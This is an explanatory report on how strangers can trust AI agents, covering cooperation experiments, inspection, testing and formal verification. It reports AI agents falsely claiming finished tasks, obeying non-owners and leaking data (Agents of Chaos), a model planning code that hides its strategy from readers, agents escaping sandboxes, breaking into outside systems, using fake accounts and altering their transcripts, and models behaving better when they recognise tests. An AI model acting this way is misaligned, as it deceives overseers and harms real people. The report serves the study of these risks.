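CoopEval (Tewolde and colleagues) tests this approach by keeping the models and games fixed and adding one of four mechanisms, which are rules or services that can put cooperation in even a selfish player's interest. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They made more than 50,000 decisions, but each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times.

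Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, there were three other social dilemmas:

- a public goods game for three players, in which contributions grow by half before everyone shares them
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and the one who names the lower number gains at the other's expense
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns

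A fifth game, the stag hunt, served as a comparison. It is a coordination problem, because a player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too.

Under repetition, a model played the same partner for multiple rounds. The prompt showed the results of the last three rounds and gave an 80% chance of another round after each one, so an agent could expect five rounds on average. If the partner cooperates until first betrayed and then always defects, steady cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns 10 points on average. Defecting from the start earns an average of 7, with 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round.

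In the reputation condition, the model met a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's recent games. Tewolde and colleagues tried two versions. The simpler one showed only the partner's own games. The fuller one also showed the earlier games of the partner's past opponents, of those opponents' opponents, and so on, which can help the model tell an unprovoked defection from a punishment.

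Mediation let players hand their move to a third party with a published plan. Each model proposed a plan, the players voted on the proposals, and each player then decided whether to delegate to the mediator with the winning plan. A good plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Under this plan, a player who delegates never does worse than one who defects without delegating, and does better if the other player also delegates.

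For contracting, each model proposed payments between the players that depended on their actions. The players voted on a proposal, and it took effect only if all of them signed. Suppose a contract makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so the contract removes the dilemma.

### Scores before and after selection

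Each score in the next table is an average across the four social dilemmas. A score of 0 means the players earned what they would if everyone defected, and 1 means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The first column of scores is for a population with equal numbers of each model. The second comes from a simulation in which models that earn more take a growing share of the population over 1,000 steps, much as users might switch to agents that make them more money. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation, where partners change every round.

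| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.321 | not run |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' games | 0.227 | not run |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracting | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the one model that sometimes cooperated, and the score falls almost to zero. With repetition, mediation or contracting, selection favours models that cooperate reliably, because they earn more together, and occasional defectors decline. Competition between agents can therefore improve or worsen their behaviour, depending on the rules.

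Selection in the simulation only changes the shares of the same six models, so it can't introduce a new agent built to exploit the mechanism. Near-perfect scores after selection are good evidence that ordinary self-interest won't destroy cooperation under these rules, but much weaker evidence that cooperation would survive a deliberate attack.

The mechanisms also helped newer models more. Under mediation, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning scored 0.868 on average and GPT-4o scored 0.243. GPT-4o's reasoning sometimes identified delegating as the best move, but the model then chose at random in order to stay unpredictable. In these games, the more capable models were better at using outside rules that rewarded cooperation, though they did not cooperate more without them.

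However, results can be unequal even when the average is high. Under contracting, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than the full-cooperation payoff, because contracts moved points between players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.557, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

### Why the mechanisms differ in practice

CoopEval proves that all four mechanisms can, in theory, support cooperation. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. If a game has a Nash equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, adding any of the mechanisms can create an equilibrium with the better outcome's payoffs. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of further rounds. The proof relies on the threat that if any player departs from the plan that leads to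 the better outcome, all players will fall back on the worse one.

For mediation, contracting, unlimited repetition and the fuller reputation record, the equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning that carrying out the threat would be rational if the occasion arose. The equilibrium isn't guaranteed to be subgame perfect for the simpler reputation record or for the short-memory versions that the models actually played.

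The theorem shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but it doesn't guarantee that players will find it. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. To cooperate instead, the models have to recognise a better plan and expect the others to follow it. Contracting and mediation make this easier, because one good proposal can solve the problem for everybody. Of the contracts that models proposed, 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 94% in the public goods game made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did.

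With a reputation record, each model has to interpret its partner's past moves for itself. A partner that defected last round may be a cheat or may have been punishing one. The models expressed uncertainty about the other player's intentions in 58% of their reasoning under reputation, far more than under the other mechanisms. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so they did not give good records the reward that the theory depends on. The fuller record also produced lower scores, although it should have helped.

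In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the difference may come from how easily an agent can use a mechanism to make a good decision. He also warns that CoopEval compares particular implementations rather than whole families of mechanisms. The voting stage may have helped contracting and mediation, and reputation might do better if agents could first agree on a norm for interpreting the record.

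The results for individual games support this caution. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the simpler reputation record scored about 0.67 in the trust game but only 0.04 in the Traveler's Dilemma. In the stag hunt, it averaged 4.96 points, compared with 4.33 for contracting. Reputation seems more promising when an agent needs reassurance about a stranger than when the stranger always gains by defecting. Real rating systems also have other problems, such as false reviews.

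Contracting and mediation also benefited from enforcement that strangers rarely have. The game's software tracked every action, made every payment and followed the mediator's plan exactly. Outside a game, somebody has to provide that enforcement, for example by holding the money in escrow.

### Prosocial agents and incomplete contracts

Real contracts also leave gaps. The furniture firm could make payment depend on how many duplicates the cleaning agent removes, but it cannot penalise copying that nobody discovers. Huang and colleagues argue that, because of such gaps, good rules will never be enough without well-disposed agents.

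Huang and colleagues start from the fact that a contract can respond only to what it can observe. If two situations look the same to the contract but call for different actions, one rule has to cover both. They then assume that, in some of these situations, none of the outcomes that are best for the group is an equilibrium for selfish players, so every possible contract loses some welfare on average. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, and they accept that it fails where contracts can cover everything. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how common and how large the gaps in contracts are.

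Their alternative is a prosocial agent, which chooses actions to maximise

u + λW

where u is its own payoff, W is the total payoff of everyone in the game, and λ is the weight it gives to that total. A selfish agent has λ = 0. An agent with a large enough λ does what is best for the group even where the contract is silent.

In the game with hidden effort, selfish agents with an enforced contract chose the cooperative action 82% of the time, but the group scored only about 40 out of 100 because they put in less effort where the contract didn't apply. Prosocial agents scored about 60 points higher. In a simpler version without hidden effort, where the contract could cover everything, the gap shrank to 16 points and was not statistically significant.

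Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated fishery, where agents shared a pond that could run out of fish. Changing the agents from selfish to prosocial raised the group's total gain by about 120 units, and an unenforced agreement raised it by about 30. Enforced contracts did not raise it, because the agents set catch limits too low and seldom revised them. Selfish agents still tried to exceed the enforced limits in 28% of rounds.

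These experiments show the value of a prosocial disposition more clearly than they show how to produce one. The prosocial agents were told to maximise the group's total, so their near-perfect scores are not surprising. Without such an instruction, Huang and colleagues estimated λ, the weight an agent gives to the group's welfare, at 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and at zero for three other recent models. None of the four estimates was clearly above zero. Only GPT-4o gave the group's welfare substantial weight.

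Prosocial agents are also vulnerable, because one selfish agent in the group can make cooperation collapse. Huang and colleagues therefore want some way to certify to counterparties that an agent is prosocial, possibly by letting agents read one another's source code. A better disposition would not remove the need for an outside check, because a stranger has to know about it before relying on it.

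### Cooperation between similar models

Agents might also cooperate because they are alike. Two copies of one model, given the same problem, will probably make the same choice. An agent that expects its partner to choose as it does only has to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both. This reasoning belongs to evidential decision theory, in which an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose. It fails under causal decision theory, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

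Suppose the other agent matches a cooperative choice with probability b and otherwise defects. With the CoopEval payoffs, cooperating earns 2b points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more when b is above 50%.

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and took ten samples of each decision. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. Their switch to cooperation was complete between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, where it did so in 70% of samples, and never cooperated at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout.

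Greater capability might make this kind of cooperation more common. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. If that trend continues, agents might cooperate with similar strangers without a court or contract to enforce it.

So far, the effect has depended little on whether the score came from a relevant test of behaviour, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it as high. A dishonest operator could exploit this by telling the firm's agent that the two agents think alike. The firm would therefore need a trustworthy source for the score, which is another form of outside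 infrastructure.

### Agents approached by people other than their owners

An agent in a game is told who the players are and what they can do, but an agent that gets requests by email or chat has to judge who is asking and whether that person has any authority. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested this in *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026). They set up six agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, each with a human owner, long-term memory, email, a chat account and control of its own virtual machine. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

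The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and accepted false identities. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another, and some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Other attempts to mislead the agents failed.

Many of these failures came from too much compliance, which a cooperation score would not measure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, giving something to the other player always helps the group, but the furniture firm's agent serves its principal badly if it gives the customer list to anyone who asks politely. An agent dealing with strangers needs to know when to refuse as well as when to cooperate, which depends partly on being able to establish who is asking.

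Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures can happen, so they did not estimate how often. They also gave the agents unusually wide permissions and did not follow the agent software's security advice against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. The study is good evidence that capable models can fail in a loosely protected setting, but it can't show how much better protection would reduce the risk.

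### Markets with unequal agents

When agents trade, one side can lose without any cheating. Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a one-week experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for employees in the company's San Francisco office. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, it took place in December 2025 with 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. Claude asked them what they wanted to sell and at what price, and then the agents did all the negotiating.

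VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the deals totaled just over $4,000, or about $22 each. Agents running on Opus, Anthropic's stronger model, completed about two more deals on average than agents running on the smaller Haiku. Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, both differences of more than a tenth of the average price.

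The participants worked for the same company, so they were not complete strangers, and the sums were small. Still, other experiments had similar results. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that stronger models won larger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers in simulated consumer markets. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, switching the seller's model changed the price reduction by up to 14.9%. A buyer with a good agent may therefore still do poorly against a seller with a better one.

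Capability can also make both sides better off. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents with private information bargained over supply-chain deals. The strongest group of models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint value, the middle group 96.4% and the weakest 91.0%. The stronger models took slightly longer, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the weakest. Better agents may waste less of a deal's value while the stronger side takes a larger share.

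The mechanisms in CoopEval might not correct such an imbalance. A contract can hold both sides to a price, but it does not make the price fair, and a clean record would not show that an agent bargains hard. The people in Project Deal did not clearly notice when a weaker model put them at a disadvantage, so they would have had little reason to complain or look for a better agent.

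## Inspecting the agent itself

The furniture firm could try to settle its doubts by examining the cleaning agent before hiring it. It could read the agent's code, test how the agent behaves, or look at what happens inside the model as it works. If this direct verification worked well enough, the firm would have little need for ratings, deposits or courts.

### Programs that read each other

The theory of reading a counterparty's code begins with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between computer programs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a version in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. A computer runs both programs, and each program can read the other's text before it acts, because a program is a file as well as a set of instructions.

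Suppose both players submit this program:

If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

With the CoopEval payoffs (2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects), the game runs as follows:

1. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2 points.
2. If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match, and the other player's program defects.
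3. The player who switched now gets 1 point for defecting or 0 for cooperating. It cannot get 3, because that requires a partner who cooperates.

Neither player can do better by changing only their own program, so the two programs form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs. The players cooperate in a single round without a reputation, a contract or a court.

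Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs of this kind can support any outcome the players' strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1 point. The outcome can therefore be unfair. If one program always cooperates and the other defects 40% of the time, the first player averages 1.2 points and the second 2.4. This can still be an equilibrium, because a player who rejects the arrangement gets at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

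The exact-copy program is fragile. Both programs would defect if one file had an extra space, or if two firms wrote equally cooperative programs in different words. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move. If the opponent also simulates, the simulations nest, but each level has probability ε of cooperating without simulating further, and every level above then copies that choice. Two such programs therefore cooperate even if their texts differ. With ε at 5%, an opponent that always defects averages 1.1 points, compared with the 2 it would get by cooperating.

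### Programs written by language models

Until recently, people had to write the programs for these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs.

The reading test used 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Twelve models predicted whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% when meaningless strings replaced the names in the code. GPT-4o mini improved from 49.4% to 80.1% when it reasoned step by step. These results suggest that better models will read programs more accurately, but the best one still misjudged about one program in eight. The programs were also short, averaging 76 lines, and the people who wrote them had no obvious reason to mislead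 a reader.

In the writing test, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players over ten matches. Before each new match, each player saw its opponent's previous program, and its own program could read the opponent's current one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the players one of three goals: to maximise their score, to do so cooperatively and without deception, or to do so using deception where it helped.

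In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. They inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when the players had past results to use. Reading code therefore seems to have mattered most while the players were still strangers.

The players also played a coin game, in which any coin earns a point but taking one of the opponent's colour makes the opponent lose two. Deceptive players did not score much higher than their opponents in either game, and every type of player generally scored highest against cooperative players. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which higher-scoring types spread. Either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but plain score-maximisers displaced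 both in the coin game.

One deceptive player in the coin game wrote a program to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this from anyone reading the code, the player planned to copy the opponent's helper functions, so that the code looked "harmless and familiar", and to add a decoy function with a simpler rule. The program it submitted left out the decoy, and a careful reader could have found the prediction step near the end. A better programmer might have hidden it properly. More capable agents are better at both reading code and hiding things in it, so the gap in capability between the two agents matters here too.

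In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs that looked for similarities in each other's code instead of an exact match. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves without coordinating beforehand. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. However, the instructions also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit for tat, so ordinary reciprocity may explain much of this cooperation.

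### From short programs to neural networks

An AI agent's behaviour comes mostly from its model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training rather than by programmers. The code that multiplies these numbers is readable, but it reveals little about what the agent will do. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that biologists still cannot explain most of a small worm's behaviour from a map of its 302 neurons.

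A computer could still compare two files of weights, so the exact-copy program would work for two identical agents. It would not help the furniture firm, whose agent has a different job and instructions from the cleaning agent. The instructions matter as much as the weights, since experiments by Huang and colleagues showed that a single line in a prompt can make a cooperative model selfish.

The firm could instead ask the cleaning agent to write a short program for removing duplicates, read the program, and run it on its own computer. The customer list would never leave the firm. This works for duplicates that a fixed rule can find, but less well if someone has to judge whether two J. Martins at one address are the same person or a father and son.

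Reading an agent's code also assumes that the code shown is the code that runs. Tennenholtz's game guarantees this because both players hand their programs to a shared computer. The cleaning agent's operator could show the firm one program and run another on its own server, so the firm would also need an attestation of what is running.

### What a clean test record shows

Testing avoids the problem of reading weights, because the tester only has to watch what the agent does. Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n trials is

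(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a perfect record would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n an upper bound at 95% confidence. The table applies this bound to the job from the decision rule with £500,000 at stake.

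| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Upper bound on expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | £15,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | £7,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | £500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | £5 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the tests alone don't show it. Testing can therefore justify small jobs with fairly few tests, while a large job needs either an enormous number of tests or some other protection.

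The firm also has to count how many chances the agent had to commit the specific failure being tested. A sample of 200 invented records gives the agent 200 chances to miss a duplicate, but only one chance to steal a customer list. The bound applies only to cases like those in the test, so the firm can't rely on it if the operator later changes the model, or if the agent steals only valuable lists.

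### Agents that recognise tests

The calculation breaks down if the agent can tell a test from a real job. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share d of the tests. Only the remaining (1 − d)n trials carry information about real jobs, so the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − d)n)

With 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the agent's rate of misbehaviour is 0.3% if it recognises none of them as tests and 3% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, and the agent could misbehave on every real job.

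Current models often recognise tests. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an experiment from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios that Anthropic built to elicit misbehaviour, but its output expressed suspicion of a test in more than 80 of them. Researchers then altered its internal activity to suppress this suspicion. Most alterations produced misbehaviour in 0% to 5% of cases, but some raised the rate to as much as 8% or 9%. Random changes had no such effect.

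The simple bound for 100 clean trials is 3%. Counting only the scenarios in which the model voiced no suspicion leaves fewer than 20 and raises the bound to at least 15%, so these trials can't rule out the 8% or 9%. This doesn't show that the model was scheming. Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test mostly reminded it of its principles, and even the altered model did no worse than its predecessor. But a counterparty cares how often an agent misbehaves on real jobs, whatever the reason.

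Counting only the suspicions a model voices can also understate the problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in an evaluation but did not say so. A tester who sees only the model's answers cannot estimate d in such cases.

Evaluation awareness also makes improvements hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used false identities to press a real developer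 to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or awareness of the test. Either would produce a cleaner test record, so more tests of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right.

The opposite mistake can also be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A dishonest operator could create the same situation deliberately by telling the cleaning agent that the furniture firm's customers are fictional.

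The firm could make its tests harder to recognise by hiding them in real work. For example, it could add a few invented customers to the real list, with email addresses that only the firm knows, and watch those addresses for unexpected mail. However, the firm would learn about a theft only after losing the list.

### Reading internal states

If an agent can disguise its behaviour, the firm might hope to learn more from what the model computes. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it uses to calculate its next words. Interpretability researchers try to work out what information these numbers carry. For example, they train simple detectors, called probes, to recognise a particular concept in the activations, such as the idea that the situation is fictional.

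The method that revealed Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken beliefs uses two more copies of the model. The first copy describes an activation in ordinary language, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training improves the pair's reconstructions, so the description has to preserve information about the activation. The training doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative as it continued. They also confirmed their findings about Opus 4.6 with independent methods. The tool also helped AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

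These methods are becoming more important because the written reasoning that many monitors read is becoming weaker evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that more capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

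Anthropic already runs monitors that work by translating activations into text, but Lindsey, who wrote the interpretability team's update, says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has also moved from trying to fully explain how a network works towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

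A monitor can be useful without being sufficient. Suppose that ten of 10,000 jobs involve theft, and a monitor catches 90% of thefts but also flags 1% of honest jobs. It would catch nine thefts, miss one, and raise about 100 false alarms. This would help a company that has other safeguards, but a company that relied on the monitor alone would have to investigate more than 100 jobs and would still suffer a theft.

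The missed thefts may also be the best planned. Henry cites experiments in which attackers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. An operator that trains its own model would have that control.

The furniture firm's more basic difficulty is that it cannot see the activations. If the cleaning agent runs on a closed model, its operator can't see them either. Only the developer can, so a stranger has to rely on the developer's report or an outside reviewer, which is an external check rather than direct verification.

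### How much an expert reviewer can establish

Even invited experts may have little access to an agent, as a case from July 2026 shows. AI agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Henry's account, investigators from METR, an independent evaluation group, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' writing and could not question the main model. The agents had researched how to alter or delete their transcripts, and had made small alterations to around 7% of those that METR evaluated.

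METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access to the internal version of the report, including material Anthropic had kept from the public. They did not inspect the models and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

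Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The unpublished examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

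If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, that reassurance weakens as its abilities improve. Better inspection would have to replace that reassurance, and evaluation awareness makes inspection harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

More access would help but may leave considerable doubt. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning and have to trust METR as well.

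Inspecting agents is difficult partly because the field is young. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that the model learned in training to game them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

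### Transparency in place of enforcement

Some theorists are more hopeful about AI agents inspecting one another than about people inspecting them. If agents could read one another's intentions and prove their commitments, they might cooperate without anyone to enforce the agreement. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends program equilibrium to agents with private information.

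In DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, two countries dispute a piece of territory. One has a strong army and could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm this, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the rival could attack. So it refuses, the rival underestimates it, and they fight. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine programs that reveal a secret only to a counterpart whose own program commits to the agreed settlement. They prove that such programs can support efficient outcomes without a third-party mediator. Similarly, the cleaning agent's operator might reveal its instructions only to an agent that could not pass them on. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this as an upper limit on what agents could achieve and acknowledge that current systems lack these abilities.

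*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers the possibility that advanced systems will redesign themselves to be easier to read, because a readable agent can make more deals. Early systems would then be poor at making credible commitments even if they were otherwise very capable, and their successors would be much better at it. For now, Mythos 5.2's greater ability to reason without writing anything down suggests that agents are becoming harder to read, although tools for reading activations are improving.

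The same essay raises several objections. Agents that developers have trained in different ways may understand each other less well than people do, since people share an evolutionary history. A more skilled agent may be able to hide its intentions from a less skilled one. An agent could also act before it makes itself transparent, for instance by changing its surroundings in a way that later benefits it. The cleaning agent could plant a copying program on the server and then delete every trace of the plan from its own memory, so that an inspection of the agent would find nothing wrong.

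One remedy in the essay is for the agents to build a much more capable system together to verify their commitments. This could work even if the agents can't inspect each other, but it would take a lot of resources, and even that system might be unable to interpret a sufficiently messy neural network. It would also be trust infrastructure, because the agents would be relying on a third party to check each other's commitments.

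Even perfectly credible commitments don't guarantee an agreement. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) drops the assumptions that agents can check each other's source code and that they will reach an equilibrium. One agent might commit to taking at least 50% of a resource while the other commits to 70%. Both commitments are credible, so neither agent can back down.

Inspecting the cleaning agent's code and weights also would not show the furniture firm what the operator does. The firm could understand the agent completely and still not know whether the operator saves a copy of every file before the agent opens it.

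## Checking the work and the computation

A buyer can also ignore how an agent works and check what it delivers. If the furniture firm gets back a correct database, it has the work it paid for, no matter who ran the agent that cleaned it. This check also works on agents that behave well only during tests, because the firm can choose which records to examine after the agent has finished.

### How cheaply a stranger can check a result

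A mathematical proof written for a proof assistant is among the easiest things to check. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software that tests each step of a formal argument against the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model makes things up while writing such a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small enough for people to verify separately, so a stranger has to trust the checker but not the author.

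Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which Claude, working largely autonomously, wrote a computer-checked proof in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. People took months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of 1995. Nobody needs to read the 13 million lines of Claude's proof, but someone does need to confirm that the final statement and its definitions match what mathematicians mean by the theorem.

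Code with tests is also easy to check, but the tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A logic bug is a fault that breaks the unwritten rules of how a program should work. For example, a shop's software might let a customer claim the same refund twice without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) warns that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

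A factual report takes more work to check, because someone has to look up each claim, as the AI fact-checker in VEX-Bench did. Reports of software flaws also take work to check. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, Claude Mythos produced 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source projects. By May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, of which 90.8% were real. If the same rate held for the other 21,119, they would include about 1,900 unidentified false alarms.

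Open-ended advice is the hardest to check. If an agent advises the furniture firm to stop selling benches, the firm has to wait a season to see the results and never finds out how many benches it would have sold.

The database job contains work from most of this range.

| Part of the job | How the firm could check it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No record has vanished | A script compares the old and new files with a list of merges | Almost nothing |
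| No exact duplicates remain | A script searches for identical entries | Almost nothing |
| The two J. Martins are one person | Someone reads their order histories or contacts them | Cases where the evidence conflicts |
| The addresses are current | The firm compares them with a postal database | People who moved recently |
| The agent chose the right customers for the mailing | The firm watches sales | What the other customers would have bought |
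| The agent kept no copy | Nothing in the finished file can show this | Everything |

The firm can make the work easier to check by asking for a list of the agent's changes along with the finished file. If the agent merges 3,000 pairs of records and lists each pair, a person can inspect a random sample of 300 merges. If all 300 are right, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, or about 30 wrong merges among the 3,000.

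The last row of the table differs from the others because an honest agent and a thief could return exactly the same file. To learn whether the agent copied anything, the firm needs evidence about how the agent did the work.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

AI can make some work much easier to check. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs have historically taken experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

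The researchers started from fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They restated the property each test checks as a mathematical claim about every input under 64 MB. Claude wrote a proof of each claim, and Rocq checked it. Testing could never cover all these inputs, because a 64 MB file contains more than 500 million bits, which allows over 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs.

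EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. Each proof establishes that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory flaw in the widely used library libexpat.

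The guarantees have several limits:

- They cover the chosen entry points, so other parts of the same library may still contain bugs.
- They assume that the program runs as a single thread, and they leave out code that it loads while running.
- They describe a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, and real hardware can misbehave in ways the model omits.
- A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. One that deleted every customer record and exited normally would satisfy the claim.

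Other work is reducing some of these gaps. RISC-V is much less common than x86, the instruction set in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. Anthropic's project also covered more than crashes in a few cases. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its published specification.

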